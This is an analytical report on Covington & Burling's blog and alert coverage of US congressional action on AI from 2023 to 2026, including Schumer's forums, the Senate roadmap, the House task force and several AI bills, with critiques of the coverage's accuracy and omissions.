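# Covington &amp; Burling's Tracking of AI Legislation and Hearings in the US Congress

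## What Covington publishes about Congress and AI, and who writes it

Covington & Burling is an American law firm. Its founders started it in 1919, expecting that federal laws, regulations and taxes would come to matter to companies everywhere. Covington says it has more than 700 lawyers in its Washington office, and its profile in Chambers' legal directory, *Covington & Burling LLP*, lists more than 1,300 worldwide. Some go to court or negotiate mergers. Others represent companies before Congress and federal agencies. They tell clients what lawmakers are likely to do and, if a client wants, try to change the outcome.

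Part of that work is public. Since at least 2023, Covington's lawyers have used the firm's blogs to publish a running account of what Congress does about artificial intelligence. These blogs include Inside Global Tech, Inside Privacy and Global Policy Watch.

Covington has commercial reasons to publish this material. If a bill would make chatbot companies check their users' ages, a company that hears of it early can prepare or ask for amendments before the bill becomes law and costs it a good deal. In its *Artificial Intelligence Toolkit*, Covington promises to turn "regulatory insight into practical advice". The posts are also advertising, since they carry the names and biographies of lawyers a reader could hire.

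### Updates, alerts and posts

Covington publishes its accounts in three formats, including a quarterly update and posts about single events. The update, currently titled "U.S. Tech Legislative & Regulatory Update", covers the quarter's government action on AI and a few related technologies. In March 2025, for example, the firm's lawyers wrote a single-event post about a Senate subcommittee hearing on the STOP CSAM Act, a bill against child sexual abuse material online, and listed what the bill would require of platforms.

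A client alert is a short memorandum on the firm's main website, with its authors' contact details. *Technology Industry Trends and M&A Outlook in the US* (Ponder, Lauber and colleagues, 2026) closely resembles one. Four associates wrote it for people who buy and sell technology companies. Its table lists the main legal sources for each area of regulation and the considerations that could affect a company's value.

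Clients may also hear things that the blogs leave out. The invitation to a September 2025 briefing, Covington's *Impact of Latest Policy Developments on the Tech Industry* (2025), offered company lawyers and government-affairs staff an "off-the-record exploration" of the coming year. The firm later posted a summary on its blog, but the frankest forecasts probably went only to attendees.

The quarterly update has changed shape several times, which makes it awkward to line up editions and compare them.

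| Period | Subjects besides AI | Litigation in the stated scope |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter 2023 | Connected and automated vehicles, data privacy, cybersecurity | Yes |
| Third quarter 2024 | Connected and automated vehicles | Yes |
| First quarter 2025 | Connected and automated vehicles, cryptocurrencies and blockchain | Yes |
| Mid-year 2025 | Connected and automated vehicles, Internet of Things, cryptocurrencies and blockchain | No |
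| First to third quarter 2026 | Connected and automated vehicles, Internet of Things | No |

The edition for the fourth quarter of 2023 (Inside Global Tech, 2024) had four bullet points on AI in Congress. It gave more space to copyright suits against AI developers, including the one the New York Times had just filed against Microsoft and OpenAI. The 2024 edition still had "Litigation" in its title, *U.S. Tech Legislative, Regulatory & Litigation Update* (Inside Privacy, 2024). By 2026, the title no longer mentioned litigation, and federal AI legislation came first in the update.

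The series also skips the second half of 2025. During that half-year, Senator Ted Cruz released a framework for federal AI law and President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Inside Global Tech's author page, *Nicholas Xenakis*, lists no quarterly update between the 2025 mid-year update and the one for the first quarter of 2026. Covington covered both events in standalone posts, but a reader who follows only the quarterly series would miss them.

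### How a bill moves, and what preemption means

The updates are written for readers who already know how a bill becomes law. A member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, which gets a number beginning with H.R. or S., and the chamber refers it to a committee. Sponsors often introduce the same text in both chambers, which is why many AI bills have two numbers. The committee may hold a hearing, where members question witnesses, and may later meet to amend the text and vote on it. A bill that wins this vote has been "reported out", but the full chamber need not take it up. Both chambers must pass identical text before the president can sign it into law.

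A Congress lasts two years. The current one, the 119th, began in January 2025 and ends in January 2027. Any bill still unfinished then lapses, though its sponsors can reintroduce it in the next Congress, where it starts from the beginning. Committee approval is therefore real progress, but it is a poor predictor of enactment. For example, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the STOP CSAM Act in the previous Congress, but the full Senate never voted on it. In February 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin announced that they would reintroduce it.

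Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. It matters for AI because states have passed AI laws while Congress mostly has not, so a federal bill can remove existing rules as well as add new ones. Bills differ in how much state law they would displace. The 2026 version of the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over digital copies of their voice and likeness, would displace state laws on such copies but spare causes of action that existed on January 2, 2025. The American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act would place a temporary moratorium on certain state restrictions on AI models.

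### The second-quarter 2026 update

Inside Global Tech's quarterly update for April to June 2026 covers AI, connected and automated vehicles, and the Internet of Things (everyday devices with a network connection). The part on Congress sorts AI bills by theme. The previous edition also did this, and its themes included nonconsensual images, chatbots and support for small businesses.

Entries in these updates usually give a bill's sponsors, number, purpose and progress. A typical entry, on the CREATE AI Act in the first-quarter 2025 edition, lists Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer as sponsors, gives the number H.R. 2385, and explains that the bill would give researchers shared computing power and data. It adds that the bill had nearly passed the Senate the year before.

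The second-quarter 2026 edition reports committee approval for the NO FAKES Act and for the GUARD Act, which would require chatbots to verify users' ages. It says the path to enactment "remains unclear", which is not much use as a forecast because no later event could contradict it. Covington's lawyers have sometimes made predictions that readers could test. Early in 2024, they wrote in Inside Global Tech that none of the AI bills of the previous quarter were "expected to progress in the immediate future".

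This edition wrongly dates the enactment of the TAKE IT DOWN Act (S. 146), which bans publishing intimate images without consent, to April 2025. The House passed the bill on April 28, but the President signed it on May 19, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signed S. 146 into Law* (2025). The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), printed as Public Law 119-12, is also dated May 19.

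Covington's lawyers had earlier reported the House vote correctly in a single post, and the Inside Global Tech mid-year update of 2025 gives the correct signing date, May 19. The mistake therefore looks like a small slip in condensing old news. It still matters a little, because the signing date set the deadline for online platforms to comply. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a report by Congress's research staff, explains that the criminal ban took effect at once, while platforms had one year to set up a removal process. That year ended in May 2026, within the quarter covered by the update that contains the mistake.

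Covington's second-quarter update also leaves a major proposal out of its federal section. On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft (bill text published for comment before introduction) of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a wide-ranging proposal that would preempt some state AI rules. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), an independent monthly summary, describes the 269-page draft. Covington covered it in a separate post in July.

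Somebody who read only the update would have missed one of the quarter's main proposals on preemption. The updates can include proposals that members have not formally introduced. For example, the edition for the fourth quarter of 2023 lists a discussion draft of the NO FAKES Act. Covington may have been saving preemption for the longer post.

### Another way to track bills: Steptoe's table

Steptoe, another law firm with a Washington practice, publishes its tracker as a table. The August 3, 2026 edition of its *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists well over a hundred bills in four groups: consumer protection, restrictions on developers and deployers, employment, and directives to federal agencies. Each row gives the bill's name and numbers, sponsors, a summary and a status, with links to the text on Congress's website. The firm revises the tracker often; the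 previous edition on record is dated June 16, less than seven weeks earlier.

The table is much better for finding a particular bill or seeing the whole field. It also shows more quickly than any quarterly summary how rarely an AI bill becomes law. Its list of enacted legislation has one entry, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, with the correct signing date. A few other bills have passed one chamber, including the DEFIANCE Act on sexual deepfakes, which passed the Senate in January 2026. Nearly all the rest are marked "Introduced".

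Steptoe's table has labels for bills that have passed a chamber or been signed, but none for committee approval. It therefore marks the GUARD and NO FAKES Acts, which committees have approved, as "Introduced", the same label it gives bills that no committee has acted on. Covington's update distinguishes between them. The table also has no column for hearings, the arguments around a bill or its prospects. Because it is organized by bill number, it has no obvious place for a discussion draft such as the Great American AI Act, although it does include the FRONTIER Act, which the same two sponsors later introduced.

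Steptoe warns that its selection is curated and does not include every AI bill. Its details also need checking. The table lists the Protect Working Musicians Act as H.R. 8894 but links to H.R. 8994, and lists the Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act as H.R. 6696 but links to H.R. 6996. It gives May 19, 2025 as the TAKE IT DOWN Act's effective date without mentioning the extra year platforms have to comply. The table is useful for finding a bill, Covington for learning why it matters and where it has stalled, and the official record for anything that depends on a date.

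### The authors and their interest

Two of the people who write Covington's accounts of Congress have worked there. Nicholas Xenakis, whose name is on the quarterly updates, was general counsel of the Senate Judiciary Committee, where he managed staff and directed legislative work. Matthew Shapanka, who writes single posts but is not an author of the second-quarter 2026 update, was chief counsel of the Senate Rules Committee under Senator Amy Klobuchar. According to his biography, Inside Global Tech's *Matthew Shapanka*, he has drafted dozens of bills and amendments and prepared dozens of witnesses for congressional hearings and depositions. Jennifer Johnson, an author of the fourth-quarter 2023 edition, has instead practiced communications and technology law for three decades, and she co-chairs the firm's technology group.

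This kind of experience helps most with procedure. Someone who has run a committee's staff knows that a bill can pass committee unanimously and still go no further, and can tell a bill that could reach the floor from one that its sponsor introduced for publicity.

The same biographies show the writers' commercial interest in the subject. Shapanka advises Fortune 200 companies on AI regulation, represents clients before Congress and devises strategies that "position clients to shape policy outcomes". An older version of the biography on Inside Privacy mentions work for "clients seeking actions by Congress". Covington's brochure *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists developers of general AI platforms among the firm's clients. The directory Chambers names one of them, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, for which Covington drafted a template agreement for licensing AI models. That was contract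 work and is not evidence of lobbying. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts Washington lobbyists' income from AI-related work in 2025 at almost $130 million, with Microsoft, Meta and Google the biggest spenders.

Whether Covington lobbies Congress for AI companies is harder to establish. The U.S. Senate (2025) lobbying database lists the firm as a registrant, with Xenakis as its contact, in a filing that concerns a private citizen and reports no activity. No filing found so far names an AI company as Covington's lobbying client. This is weak evidence that it has no such clients, because the database holds a great many quarterly filings and the law does not cover everything a layperson would call lobbying. Inside Political Law, another Covington blog, explains that a firm must register only if it employs someone who meets the legal definition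 of a lobbyist and its lobbying income passes a set threshold. Advice on strategy can fall outside both tests.

The firm's political action committee reported spending $149,246.71 between January and July 2026, according to the federal election regulator (FEC, 2026). The total does not show whether any of that spending was related to AI.

The best way to check for a slant is to read the posts, and those on AI mostly suggest there isn't one. Inside Global Tech's July 2026 post on the Great American AI Act reports that House Democrats complained the draft preempted too much, while House Republicans complained it preempted too little. In mid-2025 the firm's lawyers told readers that a moratorium on state AI laws had little chance of revival that session, which was bad news for any client hoping for one. A post on a 2025 Senate hearing about alleged censorship includes both the Republican chair's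 charges and the senior Democrat's reply.

A 2026 post on vehicle safety has a different tone and openly advises one side, describing "a window of uncommon opportunity for industry to help shape vehicle safety rules". In the AI updates, the firm's interest shows more in the choice of audience. The fourth-quarter 2023 edition opens by noting that some developments give companies an opening "for participation and comment", and the third-quarter 2024 edition points out the same opening for "industry". Readers who want to know what a bill would do for workers or consumers will often have to read the bill itself.

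## 2023: Schumer's forums and the committee hearings

In 2022, Covington's Inside Global Tech post "Artificial Intelligence and Algorithms in the Next Congress" suggested that rules on algorithms and AI "may be the next area of convergence" between Republicans and Democrats. It noted that a key committee had reached a compromise on data privacy, which members had long failed to settle. It added that the parties still disagreed, with each other and internally, about what technology companies had done wrong and what to do about it.

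Members of both parties sponsored AI bills together in 2023, but they did not agree on a general AI law.

### Schumer's plan

In June 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer, who controlled the Senate's schedule as majority leader, announced that he wanted a law on AI. He had recruited another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Covington's lawyers wrote in a post that month that Schumer's plan had five principles and a new procedure, and that he expected legislation to take months, rather than weeks or years.

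He called the principles the SAFE Innovation Framework. In Covington's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023), a client alert dated October 20, the lawyers summarized them roughly as follows:

- Security: protect the country, and protect workers whose jobs AI threatens.
- Accountability: make AI systems transparent and responsible, and hold people accountable for misinformation, bias and infringement of intellectual property.
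- Foundations: support algorithms and safeguards that protect democracy and civil rights.
- Explainability: require developers to tell the public about their systems and data.
- Innovation: keep the United States ahead in the technology.

Most of these aims don't specify what a company would have to do, though explainability comes closest to a rule. The vagueness of the aims probably helped Schumer at this stage, because a senator could endorse all five without accepting any particular regulation.

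Schumer argued that AI was too complex for public committee hearings alone. He proposed an unusual addition, a series of closed-door "AI Insight Forums" where experts, executives, unions and civil rights groups would talk in front of senators. The committees would still write and amend bills.

### Nine closed meetings

The forums ran from September 13 to December 6, 2023. In the Fortune article *2023's most pleasant surprise*, Lazzaro (2023) counted 165 guests over nine sessions. After a general opening session, the forums covered innovation, the workforce, "high impact" uses such as health and finance, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, "doomsday scenarios", and national security.

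The first forum drew by far the most attention. Its 22 guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, and more than 60 senators attended. Most of the senators could only listen. Axios (2023) reported the day before that only Schumer and the three senators working with him would question the speakers.

Schumer wanted the guests to talk to one another and look for agreement while senators and their staffs "just listen", VentureBeat reported. That aim could justify changing who asks the questions, but it doesn't explain why the press was excluded. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023), a running record for Tech Policy Press, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, who attended, called closed sessions for tech giants a "terrible precedent". Mike Capps, a software executive who spoke at the seventh forum, told Lazzaro that the closed doors had helped. He said that nobody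 was performing for television, the senators asked informed questions, and about 80 congressional staffers were taking notes.

The guest lists became more balanced after the opening session, but the defense and technology industries dominated the national security forum, where Miller found only two civil society groups and one union among the 21 guests. Time was also short at the fourth forum, where 16 guests shared two hours and Dominique Harrison, who had come to talk about discrimination in banking algorithms, got only one chance to speak.

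The senators did find general agreement. At the first forum, Schumer asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and every guest raised a hand, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*. Young said in November that he had expected more disagreement about the role of government. The show of hands did not commit anyone to a licensing scheme or a budget, however, and the guests disagreed about how government should regulate AI. Some wanted a new agency, while others preferred to rely on existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards.

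Schumer had estimated that a law was months away. By the last session, nearly six months later, he was still talking about drafting one and called the task "exceedingly ambitious". Rounds told reporters that it was time for the committees to step in. The forums led to a policy roadmap in May 2024 rather than a bill.

### What Covington reported of the forums

Covington's coverage dealt mainly with the process. The October alert explains clearly why Schumer wanted the forums and how they differed from committee work. It gives the opening session one sentence, which lists the kinds of guests but not what they said. The alert came out four days before the second of the nine forums, so it could only have covered the first.

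Two other law firms gave their clients more information about the first meeting. Akin Gump's *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023), published the same day, lists leading executives who attended and the points on which Schumer saw agreement. Mintz (2023) covered the forum and three congressional hearings from the same week in a weekly report on AI in Washington.

The forums were closed, which limited what any firm could report, but a good deal still became public, including details that a company planning its own lobbying would have wanted to know. *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office, collects the guests' statements from that session. Miller also interviewed people as they left. At the eighth forum, for example, Schumer asked 17 guests to estimate the probability that advanced AI would end in disaster.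 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said afterward that those who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the matter.

Covington also described the forums as sessions "with all Senators". That was the plan, and the first forum came fairly close, but attendance was much lower at later ones. Besides the four hosts, Miller lists two senators who attended at least part of the eighth forum and five at the ninth. This was a weakness because Schumer had justified the procedure as a way to educate the Senate.

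### The October 2023 alert

The alert is the fullest account of AI activity in Congress that Covington published that year. Covington counted nearly three dozen AI hearings in the House and Senate since January and more than 30 AI bills in that Congress. The alert doesn't list the hearings, but the figure is plausible, since Schumer said shortly before the second forum, in remarks published by Senate Democrats, that Senate committees alone had held more than 15.

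Covington then described three approaches to a comprehensive law, each with bipartisan support. Schumer's group had its principles and its forums but no legislative text. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the Senate Judiciary Committee's panel on privacy and technology. In September they had published a more specific framework drawn from the panel's hearings.

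Under the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, a new independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose AI models or models for high-risk uses. AI developers would have to disclose their training data and report failures publicly. The framework would also deny them the protection of Section 230, which shields internet platforms from most liability for what their users post. It would limit exports of advanced AI to adversaries and restrict generative AI that involves children.

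The House proposal, the National AI Commission Act (H.R. 4223), would have put the question off. The bill, from Democrats Ted Lieu and Anna Eshoo and Republican Ken Buck, would have set up a commission of 20 experts, half chosen by each party. The commission would have had six months from the last appointment to produce an interim report and another six to produce the final one. Even if Congress had passed the bill at the end of 2023 and filled every seat at once, the final report would have arrived just as that Congress was ending.

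Covington sorted the narrower bills into six groups. The table gives one example from each, with its progress as of the alert.

| Group | Example | Progress by October 20, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research leadership | CREATE AI Act: shared computing power and data for researchers | Not out of committee |
| National security | S. 1006/H.R. 1093: a report on technology sharing with Australia and the UK, including AI | Passed the House, 393–4 |
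| Disclosure | AI Labeling Act: lasting labels on AI-generated content | Introduced |
| Deepfakes | Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act: a ban on deceptive AI content in federal election ads | Introduced |
| Workforce | Jobs of the Future Act: a federal report on AI and jobs | Introduced |
| Agencies' own use of AI | AI LEAD Act: a chief AI officer in each federal agency | Approved by a Senate committee |

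Most of the bills that had advanced concerned the government itself. Committees had approved the AI LEAD Act and two bills to train federal employees in AI, but none of the listed bills that would bind private companies.

The list has small flaws. It calls the Consumer Safety Technology Act "partisan", although its named leaders are two Democrats and two Republicans. It also places the REAL Political Advertisements Act, whose named sponsors are all Democrats, in a section on bipartisan legislation.

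### Two forecasts

Covington called the future of comprehensive AI legislation "uncertain" because no consensus had "emerged around either substance or process". Members of Congress disagreed about what a law should contain and who should write it: the majority leader's group, the committees or an outside commission.

Schumer could point to a show of hands, but Covington rightly looked at whether members had agreed on the text of a bill and how to get it through Congress, and they hadn't. Some members did not want a general law at all. In a white paper quoted in the third-quarter update from Inside Privacy (2023), Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican, argued that Congress should legislate for particular uses of AI and that a single sweeping approach would stifle innovation.

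Covington was more hopeful about targeted bills. Because these bills had sponsors from both parties and many members cared about AI, the firm thought it "likely" that at least some "could become law in the near future". This wording is vague, since "could" weakens "likely" and "near future" sets no deadline. The evidence was also weaker than for the other forecast, because many bills with sponsors from both parties die in committee. Covington also treated the wide range of hearing topics as a sign of more legislation to come, but a committee can hold a hearing without planning to pass a bill.

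By early 2024, Covington's lawyers had stopped expecting quick progress on the previous quarter's bills. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, did not become law until May 2025, 19 months after the alert. The alert's deepfake section covers elections and performers but not intimate images.

In the alert, Covington expected President Biden to issue a broad executive order on AI within weeks, and he did so ten days later. This was the alert's safest forecast, because the administration had already announced its plans.

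### One hearing in the update and in the transcript

On September 12, 2023, the day before the first forum, the Blumenthal-Hawley panel held a hearing on its framework. The Senate Commerce Committee also held a hearing that day. Inside Privacy's third-quarter update lists the title and date of each hearing and describes both in one general sentence, as exploring how Congress could regulate AI while keeping the United States in the lead. It describes the framework separately.

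The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), contains much that a client would have missed. The witnesses were Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. Smith endorsed licensing, the framework's most contentious idea. He called it "indispensable" in certain high-risk scenarios and compared it to requiring a driver's license. He also warned against relying on a single agency, since the Food and Drug Administration, for example, would still have to judge AI in medicine. Dally accepted that high-risk uses might need licenses but argued that no country controls a chokepoint in AI development.

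A leading AI company was publicly asking Congress to license advanced models. That was probably the most useful news of the afternoon for other AI companies, but Covington left it out of both the update and the alert. The alert refers only in general terms to technology leaders' support for regulation.

Hartzog called the usual proposals of transparency, bias reduction and ethical principles "half measures" and asked for outright bans on some practices, including emotion recognition and predictive policing. The alert has a line on this hearing and two earlier ones by the same panel, but the only witnesses it mentions are executives and engineers from technology companies, so a client would not have learned from it that a witness had asked Congress to go further than licensing.

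Blumenthal said that enforcement should include private rights of action, which would let people sue AI companies directly. He also spoke favorably of enforcement by state attorneys general. Both measures would greatly increase a company's legal exposure, but the alert's summary of the framework does not include them.

Hawley spent much of his time on children. He pressed Smith to raise the minimum age for Microsoft's Bing chatbot from 13 and to verify users' ages, and Smith would not commit to either. The exchange was an early sign of the issue behind the GUARD Act, which a committee approved in 2026.

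The transcript also contains good evidence for Covington's forecasts. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, told the panel that the Senate was not nearly ready to write a well-designed AI bill. "I think we're more likely to take baby steps," he said, and he suggested starting with the AI Labeling Act, which he was sponsoring with Democrat Brian Schatz. Covington reached much the same conclusion five weeks later.

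No quarterly summary could include all this, but the same update gives a full paragraph to two House hearings on automated vehicles. It covers the groups that supported federal rules, the arguments about China and safety, and the lawyers' view that a federal framework "could be forthcoming". A similar paragraph on the Judiciary hearing would have been useful, especially since the Government Publishing Office did not print the official transcript until 2025, although Tech Policy Press had put a transcript online in 2023.

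The October alert is somewhat better, with short accounts of several other hearings, including one on whether inventions made with AI should be patentable and another on AI and civil rights. They describe each hearing's subject and sometimes a senator's main concern, but include little of what witnesses argued.

The quarterly updates still cover hearings poorly. The AI sections of the first two updates of 2026 name no AI hearing, although the Senate Banking Committee held one on June 11. Covington's lawyers sometimes cover a hearing in a separate post, as they did in 2025 for the hearings on the STOP CSAM Act and on alleged censorship. The censorship post has the kind of detail missing from the 2023 update.

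## 2024: the Senate roadmap and the House task force

On May 15, 2024, Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young published a 31-page roadmap for AI policy, the product of their nine forums. Covington's lawyers covered it in a post that month, along with three bills on AI in elections that a Senate committee approved the day the roadmap came out. Unlike most of the firm's earlier writing about the forums, the post contains a clear judgment, that the roadmap did not "propose or even contemplate" a comprehensive AI law.

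Covington highlighted the roadmap's one large number, at least $32 billion a year for AI work outside defense, and explained that the senators had given instructions to committees instead of writing a bill. Covington also noted that the senators offered no specific policy on algorithmic bias or intellectual property, and no benefits for workers who lose their jobs to AI.

### Checking the post against the roadmap

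The text from the four senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, confirms the figure. They took it from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an earlier advisory body, and wanted Congress to reach it "as soon as possible". The Hill's *Schumer's AI roadmap* gives 2026 as the target year, but that date is not in the senators' text.

The money would pay for research across federal agencies, unfunded parts of the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, computing power for academic researchers, and the government's new AI Safety Institute, among other things. The senators suggested emergency spending to close the gap quickly. They also wanted more money for defense but gave no figure.

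In most of the other recommendations, the senators ask a committee to "consider", "explore" or "review" something. They cite six pending bills but plainly ask Congress to pass only one, the CREATE AI Act. The others cover topics such as prize competitions, small-business loans and statistics on automation. None of the provisions they cite would restrict what a private company may build or sell.

Covington's three gaps also hold up fairly well.

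| Gap that Covington named | What the senators wrote instead |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic bias | Committees should explore how AI may affect some groups differently, "both positively and negatively" |
| Intellectual property | Committees should review reports from the copyright and patent offices and take action "as deemed appropriate" |
| Benefits for displaced workers | Committees should develop legislation on retraining and look for ways to combat disruptive job losses |

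The closest thing to an exception is finance, where the senators wanted legislation to ensure that firms use accurate and representative data in their AI models. This proposal addresses one cause of bias fairly specifically, but only in that industry.

The gap on bias mattered more than the others because, two days after the roadmap came out, Colorado became the first state to enact a law on algorithmic discrimination by AI systems. In Congress, by contrast, a requirement that companies assess the impact of their algorithms was dropped from the American Privacy Rights Act, a House bill on data privacy. The requirement was in a May draft but was gone when Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers formally introduced the bill in June. Covington reported both events in Inside Privacy's *U.S. Tech Legislative, Regulatory & Litigation Update Second Quarter 2024*.

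### Did the senators contemplate a general law?

The Senate roadmap does not propose a comprehensive AI law. The only law it calls "comprehensive" is a federal privacy law, which it supports. Covington's claim that the roadmap does not "even contemplate" a comprehensive AI law is harder to defend, because the roadmap has a two-page section on AI risks that Covington's post barely covers.

In that section, the senators ask committees to consider a "capabilities-based AI risk regime", in which the safeguards for an AI model depend on what it can do. They had heard proposals at the forums for other criteria, such as how much computation a developer uses or what a customer uses the system for. Under a capabilities test, a model that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen would face stricter safeguards even if its developer sold it as an office assistant. Where tests can't yet measure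 a capability directly, the senators suggest using a proxy for now.

The senators also ask committees to work out when the government should require developers to have a model evaluated before release. They raise the possibility of classifying AI systems that would gravely endanger national security if an adversary obtained them.

A regime of this kind would apply across industries, so it could easily form the core of a comprehensive law, but the senators did not say that it should be a single statute or even mandatory. Covington was right about where the Senate was heading, although three words of its account overstated the point. The bigger problem is that it omitted the majority leader's request to study mandatory testing before release, which was probably the most important part of the document for a company developing advanced models.

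The second-quarter update covers the roadmap in even less detail, in a paragraph that omits the $32 billion, the gaps and the judgment about comprehensive law. It also makes the roadmap sound firmer than it is. According to the update, the roadmap addresses "the need for best practices" on automation and the importance of keeping a human involved in certain high-impact tasks, but the senators had asked committees to evaluate whether best practices were needed. A client who read only the update would have learned which subjects the roadmap covered, but not that it mostly postponed decisions about them.

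### Critics and defenders

Covington's remarks about the gaps were milder than many other responses. Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected responses from outside Congress in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*. Some people in industry praised the roadmap, including IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who had been a guest at the first forum. CIO Dive reported a common complaint that the roadmap was too weak because it gave Senate committees guidance but contained no specific legislation.

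Schumer said that the Senate would not wait for one omnibus AI bill and would take up smaller bills as they became ready, according to Mayer Brown's *Senate AI Working Group Releases Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024). The senators described their recommendations as a starting point, according to IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI Working Group releases roadmap*, though in Ripon Advance's *Young, Rounds release AI policy roadmap*, Young called them the "most comprehensive and impactful bipartisan recommendations" on AI that the legislative branch had ever issued.

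Schumer's defense is partly reasonable, because AI affects the work of nearly every committee and a comprehensive bill would have given every opponent something to object to. But taking up bills one at a time only works if some of them pass, and Schumer himself controlled the Senate's schedule. The CREATE AI Act is a good test because the roadmap endorsed it and it had sponsors from both parties. Committees in both chambers approved it in 2024, but neither chamber passed it before the Congress ended.

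### Three election bills

The Senate Rules Committee approved its three bills, all sponsored by its chair, Senator Amy Klobuchar, on the day the roadmap came out. One of the post's co-authors had been the committee's chief counsel.

| Bill | What it would do | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Ban deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates | 9–2, no Republicans in favor |
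| AI Transparency in Elections Act | Require disclaimers on political ads made with AI | 9–2, no Republicans in favor |
| Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act | Have federal agencies write voluntary guidelines for election offices | Unanimous |

Covington's lawyers judged the bills' prospects from these votes. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Democrats and their allies held 51 seats. A bill with no Republican votes in committee would need at least nine on the floor, and would then have to pass a Republican-controlled House. The bill on guidelines had Republican support in committee and imposed the fewest requirements.

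All three bills had at least one Republican co-sponsor, but it takes only one Republican to make a bill's sponsors bipartisan. The committee votes are more informative because they show what other Republicans thought of the bills. The May post therefore used better evidence than the October 2023 alert, which had relied on sponsors.

None of the three bills became law before the Congress ended in January 2025. That was predictable for the first two, given their party-line votes. The third failed despite a unanimous vote, though it may well have come closer to passing. Even an unopposed bill needs a place on a crowded Senate calendar, and this one lost much of its urgency after the November election.

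In the roadmap, the senators encouraged AI companies to protect voters from false AI-generated content and pointed states to existing federal toolkits, but they did not mention any of the three bills.

Covington's second-quarter update doesn't mention them either, even though these updates usually report progress such as committee approval. It does cover a copyright disclosure bill and two bills on public awareness and school toolkits, for which it reports no progress beyond their introduction.

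### The House task force

Until then, most of the activity in Congress had been in the Senate. On February 20, 2024, Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, announced a House task force on AI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired it, with the Democrat Ted Lieu as co-chair. Inside Privacy's first-quarter update reported that each leader had appointed 12 members and that the group would write a report with principles, recommendations and policy proposals.

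Covington's *New Bipartisan House Task Force May Signal Legislative Momentum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), posted the day after the task force was announced, describes the goals of one member, Don Beyer, who was studying for a graduate degree in machine learning. Beyer hoped the group would draft, if not pass, as many as ten "major AI bills" that year, and said it would prioritize the CREATE AI Act.

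The lawyers were more cautious in the text than in the headline. They wrote that the task force "may signal renewed momentum", but that the prospect of either chamber passing a comprehensive law in a presidential election year "remains uncertain". Neither chamber passed such a law that year.

Covington was less careful about the Senate. After describing Schumer's working group and more than 30 Senate hearings, it wrote that "legislation is moving as a result", citing three bills on the government's own use of AI. But at least one of these, the AI LEAD Act, had cleared its committee before the working group's second forum. The hearings may have helped, but the forums can't have done much for that bill.

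The task force delivered its report on December 17, 2024, about two weeks before the Congress ended. Its leaders did not expect immediate legislation. In the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), Lieu called the report "only the first step", and Obernolte described it as a roadmap for Congress. Tech Policy Press' *December 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* also says the members meant it as a blueprint for future bills.

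Summaries of the House task force's report differ on its size. ANSI's *House AI Task Force Report Offers Recommendations for AI Policy* (2024), from the body that coordinates American technical standards, gives 66 findings and 85 recommendations. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) gives 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters. The second set of figures is preferable because Iyer and Hendrix quote it from the report itself. They give the length as 253 pages, while *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) gives 273.

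Congress had been divided since 2023 over whether to regulate AI sector by sector, and the task force favored doing so. This approach would leave banking regulators in charge of AI in lending and the Food and Drug Administration in charge of AI in medical devices. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework had taken nearly the opposite approach, proposing a new licensing body for advanced models.

### What Covington made of the report

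Covington's account appeared the next day as one paragraph in *U.S. AI Policy Expectations in the Trump Administration* (2024), a long post on Inside Global Tech. A search found no fourth-quarter 2024 update, where a fuller account might have appeared.

The paragraph stresses three of the recommendations: national protections against deepfakes and digital replicas, possible legislation on the safety risks of advanced AI, and a commission to study federal preemption and regulation across sectors. Covington's lawyers suggested that these might indicate what the next Congress would want to do.

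That was a sensible selection for a reader trying to look ahead. Deepfakes were the subject of the next federal law that regulated AI-generated content, and preemption became the main dispute of 2025. But the lawyers left out the report's preference for sectoral regulation. This was a more basic point for companies, because it meant they should expect to deal with their existing regulators and not a new AI agency. The lawyers also didn't indicate how much else the report covered.

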